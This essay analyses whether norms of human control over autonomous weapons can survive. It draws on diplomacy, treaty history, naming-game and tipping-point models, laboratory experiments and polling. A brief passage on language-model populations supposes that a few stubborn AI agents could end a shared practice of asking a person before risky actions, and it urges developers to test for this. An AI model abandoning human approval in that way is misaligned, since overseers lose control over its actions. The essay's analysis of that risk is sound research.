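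Even if both leaders said what Bessent reported, they promised little, because an officer who switches on a swarm in the morning counts as "involved" in whatever it attacks that afternoon. Neither government has to change its weapons, its directives or how it votes. There is also no text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

In 2024, according to published accounts of their meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet the United States and other nuclear powers later voted against a resolution on keeping human control over nuclear weapon systems, which Mexico and other countries had put to the UN's First Committee. It passed by 115 votes to 8 (Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*). The governments that opposed it may have had objections unrelated to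 its main point, but they evidently find it easier to state the principle themselves than to let others write it into a rule.

Britain has proposed a more formal agreement, the "Manchester Compact". On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

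Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so the compact may contain nothing on weapons. The G20 works by consensus among members that include the United States, Russia and China, and its declarations are political promises, not treaties. Bot Mutiny notes that Britain did not join the 50 states that asked in October for a strict mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. This gives other governments a reason to ask how much control Britain has in mind. A compact that required countries to report AI incidents, including military ones, would still be useful, because much of the argument over battlefield use rests on leaks.

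### A treaty without the main military powers

Campaigners now openly call for leaving the CCW. Governments could do this in two ways. A group of them can negotiate a treaty on its own, as Canada and others did for landmines and Norway did for the 2008 convention banning cluster bombs. Or the General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. That vote was 154 to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a separate conference.

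Either way, the text would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia, the United States and Israel almost certainly wouldn't. Opponents can point to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and those states have gone on modernising their arsenals. Ukraine and its neighbours would also have strong reasons to stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty, so it might mostly restrain countries that had no plans to build the weapons.

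Cluster bombs offer better evidence that a treaty can influence countries outside it. The United States never joined the 2008 convention, but Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales difficult. The stigma had less effect on the army, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its old stocks to Ukraine, where both sides were already using them.

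Stigma may be weaker for autonomous weapons because outsiders have trouble telling when someone has used one. A cluster bomb leaves unexploded bomblets that a photographer can find, but a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the strike, so a government accused of using an autonomous weapon can say that someone approved it. A treaty could partly address this by requiring members to record who authorised each attack, and members could refuse to buy from foreign companies whose weapons didn't keep such records.

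A treaty on autonomous weapons could also turn the 2018 pledge into law for some of its signatories. The landmine treaty forbids its members to help anyone make landmines, and a similar clause here would apply to companies and workers in every country that joined. If Britain joined, Google DeepMind's London staff could not legally help build an autonomous weapon for the Pentagon, even if their employer had signed a contract for it in California. Google could move the work to its American offices, but the law would support an engineer in London who refused to do it.

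## How large must a committed group be to keep a shared convention from tipping?

While there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, engineers and companies that insist on human approval for each strike do so partly because they expect others to do the same. Researchers have studied how many committed opponents it takes to overturn such a shared expectation and, much less often, how many committed defenders are needed to preserve it. Much of this work uses the naming game, a simple model in which people talk in pairs and try to agree on a name for something.

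### How the naming game works

The version with two opinions can stand for a dispute about weapons. Suppose everyone in a large company believes that a person must approve each strike, which is the norm. A few newcomers think it is enough if a person can cancel a strike, which is the rival view. The game repeats these steps:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker voices the view they hold. A speaker who accepts both views picks one at random.
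3. If the view is new to the listener, the listener now accepts both, and the speaker doesn't change.
4. If the listener already accepted that view, both people keep it and drop the other one.

Committed people speak and listen like everyone else but never change their view.

Suppose Ben, an ordinary follower of the norm, hears a challenger and starts to accept both views. If the next person he listens to voices the norm, he goes back to it. He gives up the norm only if he first agrees with someone on the rival view, which seldom happens when only one person in twenty holds it. But each convert makes such agreement more likely for everyone else, and this feedback creates a tipping point.

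### Challengers without opposition

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues calculated the tipping point for a very large population whose members can all talk to one another. If more than about 9.8% are committed challengers, everyone else adopts their view. Below that share, the norm loses some followers and then stabilises.

A survey taken just before the norm tips would still show a comfortable majority for it. When challengers make up almost 9.8% of the population, about 65% of people hold only the norm, 16% accept both views, and the remaining 19% or so are challengers and their converts. A few more challengers would be enough to eliminate the norm.

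How long a convention takes to tip depends on the size of the population. A round is enough conversations for each person to speak once and listen once on average. Above the tipping point, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of rounds. Below the tipping point, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the population. If a company of 100 people kept the norm for 1,000 rounds on average, a company of 200 would keep it for about a million and one of 300 for about a billion.

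Those companies would still lose the norm eventually, because an unlucky run of conversations would make the rival view common enough to take over. Nobody would voice the norm after that, so it couldn't return. Any finite population with committed challengers and no committed defenders will eventually lose its norm in this way.

The delay could outlast the company, but it is sensitive to the number of challengers. Xie and colleagues found that the exponent in the waiting time is roughly proportional to the distance to the tipping point raised to the power 1.65. Suppose the norm in the company of 200 would last a million rounds with 5% challengers. If their share rose to 7.4%, halfway from 5% to the tipping point, the expected time would fall to around 80 rounds, although the norm's majority would still look secure.

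*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) similarly describes real norms as states that can last very long but not forever. Its main example is footbinding in rural China. The Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, but most women in northern rural counties still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. Families then abandoned it within about 30 years. The example fits the model's pattern of long stability followed by sudden change, but it doesn't test the model's 9.8% figure because nobody counted the committed people on either side.

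### Adding committed defenders

Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, gave the norm committed defenders. In their model, let *n* be the share of the population who are ordinary people holding only the norm, *r* the share who are ordinary people holding only the rival view, and *b* the share who accept both. *D* is the share of committed defenders and *C* the share of committed challengers. The five shares add up to 1, and in a very large population they change as follows:

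*change in n = −nr + b² + nb + 1.5Db − Cn*

*change in r = −nr + b² + rb + 1.5Cb − Dr*

The norm loses followers when they hear the rival view from ordinary people (−nr) or from challengers (−Cn). When two undecided people meet, the speaker voices the norm half the time and both become followers, which adds b². Undecided people also return to the norm after talking to ordinary followers (nb) or defenders (1.5Db). A defender counts for 1.5 because an undecided listener always adopts the defender's view, while an undecided speaker adopts it half the time. An ordinary follower counts for 1 because undecided speakers sometimes make ordinary followers undecided.

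The population is in a steady state when both changes are zero. The table gives the largest share of challengers that still allows a steady state with a majority for the norm.

| Committed defenders | Challengers needed to tip the norm | Lead the challengers need over the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 12.8% | 2.8 points |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.3 points |

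In a company of 1,000 people, 50 committed defenders of a norm would force the challengers to find only 13 more committed supporters. The effect is small because the defenders were already following the norm and voicing it to colleagues. Commitment only stops them from wavering, whereas each new committed challenger takes a supporter away from the norm. Later defenders have a larger effect, and going from 100 to 150 would force the challengers to find another 25 people.

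The two views are symmetric in the model, so the table also applies with the roles reversed. If challengers make up 5% of the population, the rival view can't stay dominant once defenders exceed 11.1%. The norm would then recover even if every ordinary person had abandoned it. This is the most secure position defenders can have in the model, and it requires about twice as many defenders as challengers.

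When 5% of the population is committed to each side, whichever view starts ahead can dominate for a very long time. In a finite population, chance can eventually overturn that view. If the norm collapses this way, chance can also restore it later, because its defenders never stop voicing it, so even a group too small to prevent a collapse can make it reversible. In a simulation with 15.4% committed to each side, the majority switched back and forth repeatedly.

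Sudden tipping disappears when committed defenders exceed √10 − 3, or about 16.2%, of the population. There is then only one steady state, and support shifts gradually as the committed groups grow or shrink. The norm may still lack a majority. With 20% committed on each side, the equations give the norm and the rival view about 43% each, counting committed people, while 14% accept both. If challengers then rise to 25%, the norm's support falls to 32% and the rival's rises to 56%. The rival now has a majority, but defenders can see the decline coming and win back support by recruiting, without first having to pass a distant threshold.

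### What happens if people copy the last speaker

The voter model is simpler than the naming game because a listener adopts whatever view the speaker voices and never accepts both. One conversation with a challenger is therefore enough to convert someone. In the naming game, people can accept both views and then return to the norm, which gives it protection it lacks in the voter model.

If one side has committed people and the other has none, the committed side wins however small it is. Wyse and Foxall (2024) show why in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*. Ordinary people convert one another equally often in both directions, so these conversions cancel and only the challengers' influence remains. The norm loses half its remaining followers about every 69 rounds with 1% challengers, and every seven rounds with 10%. *The emergence of consensus*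 reports a similar result for the Moran process, another copying model, in which a single committed person can be enough.

According to earlier work that Xie and colleagues summarise, when both sides have committed people, the norm's average support equals the defenders' share of those people. Fifteen defenders and ten challengers would give it 60% support on average. Support changes smoothly with the sizes of the two groups, so there is no tipping point. The norm also gets no advantage from being established first. If 5% of the population defend it and 10% challenge it, a third of the population support it on average, whereas it would keep its majority under the naming game's rules.

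Defenders of a norm therefore need to know how readily people change their minds, as well as how many challengers there are. An engineer who drops an objection to a weapons project after hearing that one colleague has accepted it behaves as in the voter model. The norm lasts longer if engineers wait until they have heard this from several colleagues.

### Ten groups, 194 people and ten cents

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. The software repeatedly paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for the face without seeing the other's answer. Both players earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total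 could fall below zero. Players didn't know who their partners were or how many people were in the group.

Each group soon settled on one name. Then people working for the researchers, who made up roughly 15% to 35% of a group, all began typing a different name and never gave it up.

These confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25%. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name by the last round. Most ordinary participants adopted it in the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more. Between 72% and 100% did so when confederates were 25% to 27% of the group, and all did at 31%. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

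The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game probably lay between them. The estimate can't be more exact with only ten groups of 20 or 30 people, because chance matters a lot in groups that small.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants had no moral reason to prefer one name, couldn't lose a job over it, and risked only ten cents a turn by holding out. Ye and Zino point out that groups often enforce norms by punishing people who break them, which sets norms apart from conventions such as names. An engineer who thinks it wrong to let software choose human targets would presumably be harder to convert than a participant who is used to a particular name. But engineers also have much more to gain by giving in than the participants did.

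### What defenders might have changed

No published experiment seems to have included committed defenders. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes another online game, with 12 players per group, in which the only committed players were computer players that promoted a new choice.

Centola's model of the participants allows a rough prediction. It assumes that people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of their choices. Wyse and Foxall turned this model into equations for a large population. With defenders added, its steady states satisfy

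*h = C + (1 − C − D) × M(h)*

where *h* is the chance that the next name a person hears is the new one, and *M(h)* is the chance that the new name then makes up most of that person's last 12, with ties counting as half.

Without defenders, the tipping point is 24.2%, the same as in Centola's simulations. It rises only to about 25.5% with 10% defenders and about 27.3% with 20%. Sudden tipping disappears only when defenders exceed about 31.5%, nearly twice the figure in the naming game. A person who remembers 12 encounters is already quite steadfast, so making them a committed defender changes little until the group is close to tipping.

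Researchers could test this cheaply in a laboratory. In a group of 24, three confederates would keep using the old name while others pushed the new one. The equation implies that the challengers would need seven people instead of six. Detecting such a small difference would take many groups, but a few dozen might be enough if defenders mattered much more than the equation implies.

### Why 25% is not a constant

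Centola and colleagues didn't expect the tipping point to be 25% in every case. In their simulations, it was a little over 10% when people remembered four encounters, but 40% when they remembered 100. It fell below 10% when the new convention was worth twice as much as the old one. A norm that costs its followers money is therefore easier to overturn than an arbitrary convention, such as a name for a face.

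The tipping point also depends on who talks to whom. It is slightly lower in sparse random networks, where each person has only a few contacts, than in populations where everyone can talk to everyone. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, 200 people had six contacts each on average. With 10% committed on each side, the norm's majority survived 2,500 steps. With the challengers at 12.5%, it collapsed within 250 steps, even though this was below the 12.8% tipping point in the table for a fully connected population.

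Separate communities protect a norm much better than a mixed network does. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran the game on the links among 1,222 American political blogs from 2004, which formed liberal and conservative camps with few links between them, and then on the same network with the links shuffled to remove the camps. They also compared challengers picked at random with the most active ones. The ranges cover two starting points, one in which the rival view already dominated one camp and one in which only the challengers held it.

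| Network | Challengers picked at random | Most active blogs as challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate camps | 15% | 4–5% |
| Same blogs, links shuffled | 5–9% | 0.4–0.9% |

The camps help a norm survive because their members mostly hear their own side's view. If AI researchers and arms manufacturers seldom talk to each other, the researchers' norm might last a long time among researchers but would have little influence on the manufacturers.

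Activity made an even bigger difference in the same team's simpler model, in which only listeners change their minds. Challengers had to make up about 7.2% of the population to tip the convention when they were chosen at random, but only 0.1% to 0.2% when they were the most active people. The simulations didn't include defenders, but the model's rules favour neither view, so very active defenders should also have more influence than the same number of less active ones. One well-known scientist who keeps raising the subject might do more for a norm than a hundred people who sign a pledge once and never mention it again. Mistry and colleagues acknowledge that real activists tire, which their model leaves out.

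Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, studied discussions in groups instead of pairs and found that the critical share also depends on how those groups form. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the share shifts when people move around, and cites experiments from 2021 showing that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. Measuring those features is a more promising approach for defenders of a norm than borrowing a percentage from a different population.

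### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with copies of a language model instead of people. Most of their populations had 24 copies. Each copy saw a record of its own recent encounters and chose a letter. It gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added copies that always chose a different one.

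The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the letters even without any committed copies. Ashery and colleagues attribute this to a preference that emerges as the copies interact, even when a single copy asked once shows none.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found the same imbalance in larger simulated populations. For one pair of conventions, a population switched from the first to the second when 3% of its copies were committed to the change, but switching it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. In some other cases, the population abandoned a convention without any committed group, or no committed group of any size could replace it.

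Results also vary widely between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports tipping results for nine open-weight models. The smallest tested minority that overturned a convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. The other two didn't tip even at 40%. Bin Tareaf also found that models agree on a name largely because they already favour the same names, and that describing a persona in a table instead of a sentence stopped one model from forming conventions. These model populations are therefore poor evidence about how human engineers would behave.

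They are better evidence about AI agents that work together. If such agents had settled on asking a person before taking risky actions, a handful of stubborn agents might end that practice, or even a large group might fail to. A developer would have to test that convention with that model, in both directions. Knowing that the agents had followed it so far wouldn't be enough, because a committed group of 3% can still overturn a convention that seems universal.

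### Signatories and committed people

In these models, a committed person never changes their mind, voices the same view in every conversation and never leaves. Signing a pledge doesn't show that someone is committed in this sense. Some signatories would refuse weapons work whatever the consequences, but others would refuse only while most colleagues did, which makes them ordinary followers of the norm. Most of the teenagers in Rosenbaum's study later denied having pledged.

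Commitment can also fade. *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation* examines populations in which commitment wanes, with either one committed group or two competing ones. These populations also have critical shares, but we can't tell from the number of people who initially sign a pledge whether the group will later be above or below them.

Resigning in protest is among the strongest evidence of commitment an employee can give, but it also removes a defender from the company. Suppose 10% of a large workforce are committed defenders and 12% are committed challengers. According to the naming-game table, the challengers need 12.8%, so the norm survives. If half the defenders resign and ordinary employees replace them, the challengers need only 11.1%, and the norm collapses. The resignations might still be worthwhile if the publicity won over people elsewhere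 or delayed the project, but the model doesn't include either effect.

Known signatories make up around 0.5% of Alphabet's staff and perhaps an equally small share of the AI workforce. Even if all of them were fully committed, they would barely move the tipping point. But a norm can survive for a very long time without committed defenders if it has few enough challengers, so a low number of signatures doesn't mean the norm is about to fail. Judging the danger also requires knowing how many people are determined to remove human approval and how often the undecided hear from them, but nobody appears to have measured either.

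The models fit companies less well than employees. Anthropic was one of nine companies (11%) that the Pentagon wanted as suppliers for its classified networks, but a tipping point calculated for a very large population means little for nine firms. The companies were also under pressure from a customer with money and legal powers, whereas people in the naming game influence each other only by talking. Xie and colleagues intended their model for situations in which people lose little by changing their minds, but a company can lose a lot by either refusing or accepting a Pentagon contract.

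## Can a committed minority hold a norm when breaking it pays more each year?

In the naming game, neither name has an advantage over the other, so people switch only in order to agree. A norm that requires a person to approve each strike is harder to keep, because whoever drops the requirement gains an advantage, and better AI increases that advantage. An officer who needs a minute to check each target can approve 60 an hour. This holds up very little if the software finds 30 targets an hour, but if a later version finds 600, waiting for approval means giving up nine out of ten.

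Centola and colleagues' simulations included a more rewarding alternative, but its advantage never changed. With AI, the advantage of breaking the norm may grow every year, so a committed group that is large enough today may be too small later.

### A model with rising costs

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A share *k* of a large population always complies with the norm. Everyone else has a private cost of complying, and complies only if the share of people who comply, *x*, is greater than that cost. Someone with a cost of 0.6, for example, complies as long as more than 60% of the population does. These private costs follow a bell curve with mean *m* and a spread (standard deviation) *s* of 0.25. Compliance is steady when

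*x = k + (1 − k) × Φ((x − m)/s)*

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of uncommitted people whose cost is below *x*. Better AI raises *m*.

Suppose nobody is committed, and *m* starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.02 a year. At first 97% of people comply. Three and a half years later 92% still do, so the norm looks healthy. Over the next year compliance falls to 83%. Then, at *m* ≈ 0.59, a chain reaction like the one among the ten engineers reduces compliance to 1%.

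| Committed share | Mean cost at which the norm collapses | Compliance just before | Compliance just after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 83% | 1% | None |
| 10% | 0.61 | 82% | 12% | 0.9 years |
| 20% | 0.63 | 81% | 25% | 2.0 years |
| 30% | 0.66 | 78% | 42% | 3.4 years |

A committed fifth of the population delays the norm's collapse by about two years but does not prevent it. After the collapse, 25% of people still comply, but most of them belong to the committed group. Only about one in sixteen of the others still follows the norm.

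If more than about 37% of people are committed, compliance declines smoothly instead of collapsing suddenly. With 40% committed, compliance falls from 95% to 45% over the ten years in which *m* rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Defenders would have much more time to notice and respond. But by then only 8% of the uncommitted still comply, and if *m* keeps rising, eventually none of them will.

A committed minority can hold the norm indefinitely if the incentive to break it stops rising early enough. If *m* levels off at 0.62, a committed 20% keeps total compliance at about 88%, whereas without them the norm would already have collapsed. If the incentive rises too far, the same group, equally determined, only postpones the collapse.

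The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If *m* rose twice as fast, the delays would be half as long. If the spread of private costs were above about 0.40, compliance would decline smoothly even with nobody committed.

### From coordination to temptation

A different kind of model may explain why committed people lose influence as the gain from breaking a norm rises. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) models a population whose members play a game in pairs. If the players are two rival companies, each earns 1 if both keep a human in the loop and 0 if both remove the human. If only one removes the human, it earns *T* and the other earns *S*.

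If *T* is below 1 and *S* is below 0, each company does best by doing what the other does. Both would like to keep the norm, and each will keep it given some confidence that the other will too. Once *T* rises above 1, a company earns more by breaking the norm whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Better AI could push *T* above 1 even if no one's values change.

In the simulations, people tended to copy others who earned more, while a committed group always cooperated. In the coordination game, nearly everyone cooperated once the committed group made up about 15% of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the committed group had little effect on how many others cooperated in the end, but it made the population take longer to settle.

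Committed people even made things worse in a third game, in which *T* is above 1 but *S* is above 0. The more people always cooperated, the less everyone else cooperated, because they could exploit those who were committed. Something similar could happen among AI suppliers, because a company that knows its rivals will never accept a weapons contract knows it would have the business to itself.

These results depend on how people imitate one another. Under another standard imitation rule, a committed 30% was enough to produce cooperation in all the games. In networks where a few members have very many contacts, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose markedly once the committed group exceeded about 25%. Cardillo and Masuda mainly studied whether committed people could create cooperation, so their simulations are less direct evidence about preserving an existing norm.

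### How norms fared in the laboratory

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put people under gradually growing pressure to abandon a norm. They recruited 1,020 students in California and divided them into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, the software paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. But in every period, each person had some chance of switching to a preference for green, until everyone earned more from green.

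Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger if more of the society chose the other colour. The first people to switch therefore paid the most. If *b* is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the largest possible penalty, then

*tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p*

If the gain is 40% of the largest penalty, for example, the threshold is 30%. Once that share of people has switched, even those who don't expect to influence anyone else do better by joining them. The researchers predicted that societies with thresholds below about 35% (where the gain is 30% of the largest penalty) would abandon blue and that those with higher thresholds would keep it.

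None of the six societies with a threshold of 43% abandoned blue, while 11 of the 12 with thresholds of 30% or 23% did. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies, including six in which people set the penalties themselves. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the share choosing green in the 43% societies never exceeded 20%, although nearly everyone would have preferred a switch by the end.

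This is encouraging for defenders of human control, because it means a norm can survive after nearly everyone has lost their private reason to follow it. But the penalty has to stay large compared with the gain. In the experiment, the gain to each person stayed the same even as more people came to want the change. If the gain from removing human approval doubled every two years, doubling the penalty would keep the norm in place for only two more years.

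Critics of a strict human-approval rule can also cite this result, because the surviving blue norm was harmful and kept people from earning more. When people could set the penalties themselves, they raised them over time to avoid the costs of a messy transition, and five of six societies stayed with blue. If software one day made far fewer fatal mistakes than officers do, a strongly enforced norm might similarly keep officers in charge long after most people thought the norm was wrong.

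A poll revealing people's preferences led most societies to abandon blue, even with a 43% threshold. Surveying AI workers about military contracts could therefore strengthen a norm or destroy it, depending on what the majority privately wants.

#### Copying the bad examples

In Andreoni's experiment, penalties discouraged people from leaving the norm. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues studied a norm that nobody could enforce. At the start of each of 20 periods, 842 students each had $10, with another $10 set aside for a charity the student had chosen. They could give money to the charity, take money from it, or leave both amounts alone. A separate test confirmed that students thought it was inappropriate to take money, yet more than 40% did so in the first period.

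Students who never saw what others did behaved much the same throughout. Those who could see the choices of one or three other students took an average of $2.19 more from the charity than they had at the start. They reacted to people who took money and ignored people who gave it. For every dollar others took on average, a student gave about 24 cents less in the next period.

This is a serious problem for people who hope to lead by example, because an engineer who keeps refusing weapons work may influence nobody, while one who accepts it may influence several colleagues. Campaigners also have to publicise breaches to punish them, and the publicity may encourage more.

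The erosion nearly stopped in another version of the experiment, in which students also learned whether others in their group knew when Philadelphia's baseball team had last won the World Series. With this small sign of who was like them, students copied good examples as well as bad ones and took only 75 cents more than at the start. A shared profession could plausibly have a similar effect among AI researchers. But the temptation in this experiment was small and constant, and only one randomly chosen student per session was paid based on a decision in the game.

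#### Thirty days of shared risk

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 30-day experiment with 286 people in Spain. On each of 28 days, every participant joined a new group of six and received 100 points. If the group contributed at least 300 points to a common pot, everyone kept their remaining points. If it contributed less, they could lose those points, with a probability of 90% in one half of the experiment and 60% in the other.

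Norms were stronger when the risk was higher, as measured by how closely people agreed about what to expect and how accurate their expectations were. Groups facing the 90% risk reached the target 75% of the time, compared with 48% for groups facing the lower risk.

When the risk dropped from 90% to 60%, people still contributed an average of 49.3 points, 2.6 more than those who had faced the lower risk from the start. Their contributions then fell by about a third of a point a day, a rate that would erase the extra 2.6 points in about eight days. The stronger norm lasted longer, but it too seems to have delayed a decline.

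If these results carry over to AI, people who believe that losing human control would be catastrophic may form a firmer norm than people who see it as a minor risk. The experiment didn't test whether such a norm would survive a growing temptation to break it, because the researchers varied the danger but kept the reward for holding back points constant.

The results also give some support to public pledges. People planned to contribute 34 points if they learned that most of their group contributed little and expected little of others. They planned 44 if the group contributed more but still expected little, and 49 if it contributed little but believed everyone ought to contribute more. Learning what others considered right raised planned contributions more than learning what they did. A pledge shows what its signers consider right, so it might support a norm even after some breaches, provided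 people still believe the signers mean it.

### One willing supplier is enough

A norm that 88% of companies follow sounds successful, but a military that wants a system without human approval needs only one capable supplier. Suppose there are eight, and each independently refuses with 95% probability. The chance that all eight refuse is

*0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66*

The customer therefore finds a willing supplier about a third of the time, although each company is very reliable on its own. If the customer asks again the next year and the companies decide afresh, the chance that all eight refuse both times is 44%. For all eight to be 95% likely to refuse in a single year, each company would have to be about 99.4% likely to refuse.

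Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. If they would all refuse or all accept together, the chance of a joint refusal could be as high as 95%. If no two ever accepted together, it would be 60%. The Pentagon arranged for alternatives seven months before its dispute with Anthropic became public. In July 2025 it awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

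A minority has more power when a project needs every supplier. If a project depends on eight companies and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 34%. A single company that makes an essential chip can do more to stop a weapon than seven of eight companies that sell similar language models. The same is true of employees with rare skills.

Substitution also limits how long a refusal can delay a weapon. In the model where the incentive to break the norm grows each year, a committed fifth of the population keeps compliance widespread for two extra years. But if one person who doesn't comply can supply the whole market, the customer doesn't have to wait for the norm to collapse. A refusal then delays the weapon only until the customer has found and prepared a replacement.

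### When a delay is worth having

Delay is valuable if something more durable may arrive in the meantime. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 needed to last only until scientists and officials had written safety rules. If there is a probability *q* each year that a binding rule or better technology arrives, then *d* extra years give it a chance of

*1 − (1 − q)ᵈ*

of arriving in time. For *q* = 15%, two extra years give a 28% chance. For *q* = 2%, they give only 4%. The same sacrifice by the same committed people could therefore be well worth making or nearly pointless, depending on how close the alternative is. Governments have given themselves until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, so two years could matter a great deal if that instrument turns out to be binding.

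A delay can also prevent harm while it lasts. If an early autonomous weapon would have hit the wrong people, every year without it saves some of them, even if armies adopt it later. The early models would probably be the least reliable. But if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, more people would die each year it was delayed. And if only one side in a conflict waits, its enemy may gain an advantage that outlasts the delay.

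### Public opinion when rivals have the weapons

Public disapproval is one of the main penalties for breaking a norm that no court enforces. If people stop disapproving once a rival country has autonomous weapons, that penalty weakens when the incentive to break the norm is growing.

Political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, then tested how firm that opposition was. Before asking for an opinion, he told some people that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose, and he concluded that opposition was "contextual" (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*).

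Carpenter (2016) objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Among people to whom Horowitz gave no arguments for the weapons, 48% opposed them and 38% supported them, which Carpenter considered the better measure of conscience. The experiment included no scenario in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that he was testing whether opposition would survive favourable arguments, and that he expected unfavourable ones to strengthen it.

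Carpenter's question is better for finding out what people think before a debate starts, while Horowitz's experiment is closer to what happens when a government argues for a weapon during a war. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China included the kind of information Carpenter had left out. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected people similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

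Horowitz also told students in a lecture that when Americans hear that adversaries are already developing and using the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away" (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Later polls support a milder version of that claim. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing it too. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults similar questions in spring 2025, and found that 39% supported developing autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). If other countries developed them first, support rose to 53%, but 32% still opposed it.

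In a survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that support for developing AI weapons rose when people learned that either rivals or allies were developing them. But competition from other countries did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their own country to keep up and also want every country to stop, without contradiction. In Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reported that 60% to 64% found arguments against the treaty convincing, including that it could give enemies the upper hand, but most people still supported it.

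People who object to AI weapons on principle may be less likely to change their minds than those worried about malfunctions. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its likely results. Better AI could reassure someone who fears mistakes, but it gives someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill no new reason to accept the weapon.

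Some evidence suggests that the second kind of objection is widespread. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions influenced views of that use most, and views of military AI in general much less. In the European countries, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more, which again suggests that a threat makes restraint less popular.

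Some older weapons have a stigma that can persist even when using them would be advantageous. *Too Brutal for War* reports that people often preferred military strikes with more accepted weapons over strikes with less accepted ones, such as chemical weapons, even when the latter would be more effective or kill fewer people. Autonomous weapons have no comparable history, so campaigners can't count on such a stigma already existing, though one may develop.

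### What could make restraint last

#### Penalties that grow with the temptation

In Andreoni's formula, a norm remains safe if the penalty grows as fast as the gain from breaking it. A fixed fine would slowly lose its effect as the gain grew, but a fine set at four times the profit from a breach would rise automatically. The gain would then always be 25% of the penalty, which gives a tipping threshold of 37.5%, just above the level at which norms survived in the experiment.

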